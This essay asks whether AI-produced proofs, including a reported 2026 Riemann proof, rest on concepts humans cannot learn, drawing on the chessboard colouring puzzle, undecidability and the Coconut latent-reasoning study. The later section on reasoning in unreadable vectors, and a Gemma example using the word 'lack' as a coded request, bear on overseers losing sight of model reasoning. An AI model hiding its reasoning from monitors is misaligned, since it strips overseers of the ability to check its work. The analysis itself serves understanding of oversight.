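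A single concept can make a proof much shorter. In a well-known puzzle, two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. A computer could show that this is impossible by trying every arrangement, and each step of its long report would be easy to check. The colours of the squares give a shorter proof. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. A mind that could not form the idea of colouring the squares would have only the computer's report.

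The reply is a good account of understanding, but it proves less than it seems to. An idea can shorten a proof only through a definition or a lemma, which a machine could write in Lean and people could read. The colouring idea, for instance, becomes a rule that sorts squares by whether their row and column numbers add up to an even number. People might not see why such a definition was useful, or might never learn to think with it. That would be a limit on what they can understand, and could amount to cognitive closure in McGinn's sense. But they could still state the definition and the theorem, so neither would be ineffable.

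Some theorems also have no short proof at all. No computable formula can take the length of any statement and give a limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one. With such a formula, a computer could decide whether any statement has a proof by checking every text up to that limit, and in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide this for every statement. So whatever computable formula we choose, some provable statement needs a longer proof than the formula allows, even if it allows 10^100 symbols for a statement of 100 symbols. The length of a proof includes its definitions, so inventing a better concept would not help. Only a new axiom might help, and people would need a reason to believe it.

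A long machine proof could therefore mean that nobody has found the right idea yet, that the right idea is beyond people, or that there is no such idea. We can't tell which from the proof's length. Alpöge expects to find such an idea for the Riemann hypothesis, because he thinks the problem "should be easy" and seems hard only because mathematicians are looking at it the wrong way. Fifty years of failure to find one for the four-colour theorem fit any of the three explanations.

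Better evidence would be a short proof that people could not learn to use. For example, a machine might prove the four-colour theorem in two pages of Lean with one new definition. Other machines might then use the definition to solve further problems, while mathematicians who had studied it for years with the machine's help still could not predict where it would be useful. This would strongly suggest that the machine had a way of thinking that people could not acquire. No result from 2026 looks like this, and by early December mathematicians had had only about two weeks to study the Riemann proof.

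A concept might also guide a machine to a proof without appearing in it. Conrad complained that it was outrageous for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Calegari defended Alpöge by borrowing Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book, from which Alpöge had taken the right one. But nobody finds a particular book in such a library by chance, so something in Claude must have distinguished promising steps from useless ones. Tao similarly thought it highly unlikely that brute force had found the Jacobian counterexample. Whatever guided Claude is in its activations, and the code contains only the result.

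### Reasoning in internal vectors

When a model writes out a chain of thought, people can read at least some of what guides it. A model could also reason in lists of numbers, called *vectors*, that nobody can read directly. Shibo Hao and colleagues described one such model, Coconut, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024).

An ordinary language model ends each step with a vector, which it uses to choose the next word. It then adds that word to its input for the next step. Coconut skips the choice of word and uses the vector itself as the next input. It does this several times, then writes its answer in words.

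A vector can hold far more information than a word. The researchers used GPT-2, an old and small model that chooses among about 50,000 words and parts of words, so each choice carries at most about 16 bits. The vector has 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each could hold up to 12,288 bits. The model therefore doesn't have to choose a single next step, as it does when it writes a word.

In one example, the model had to work out how far someone runs in a week if they run three 60-metre sprints three times a week. When the researchers converted its first vector into scores for words, both "180" and "9" scored highly. Each number is the result of a possible first step. A person could calculate 180 metres per session and multiply by 3, or calculate 9 sprints per week and multiply by 60, and get 540 metres either way. The vector seems to have encoded both first steps. Nobody could have read this from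 its 768 numbers, but they represented ordinary arithmetic.

Keeping options open helped on logic puzzles that required searching through many connected facts, where Coconut answered about 97% correctly, compared with about 78% for a model that reasoned in words. It did not help on school mathematics problems, where Coconut answered about 34% correctly, compared with 43% for the model that reasoned in words.

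The human brain is a similar case. When someone thinks that birds fly, nobody can read the thought from the firing of their neurons, but that does not make the thought alien. Even a model that writes out its reasoning computes each word with vectors, so reasoning in vectors alone removes a source of evidence about the model's concepts but does not necessarily change them.

The sprint example does not prove that everything in such vectors is familiar either, because the researchers converted the vector into scores for existing words. Like the Jacobian lens, this method could not have displayed a concept that has no word. If developers trained a powerful model to reason this way, they might be unable to tell whether it was doing ordinary mathematics in an unfamiliar code or using a concept that no person has. Making models reason in words would help but not remove the problem, since Gemma used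 the ordinary word "lack" as a request for a short answer.
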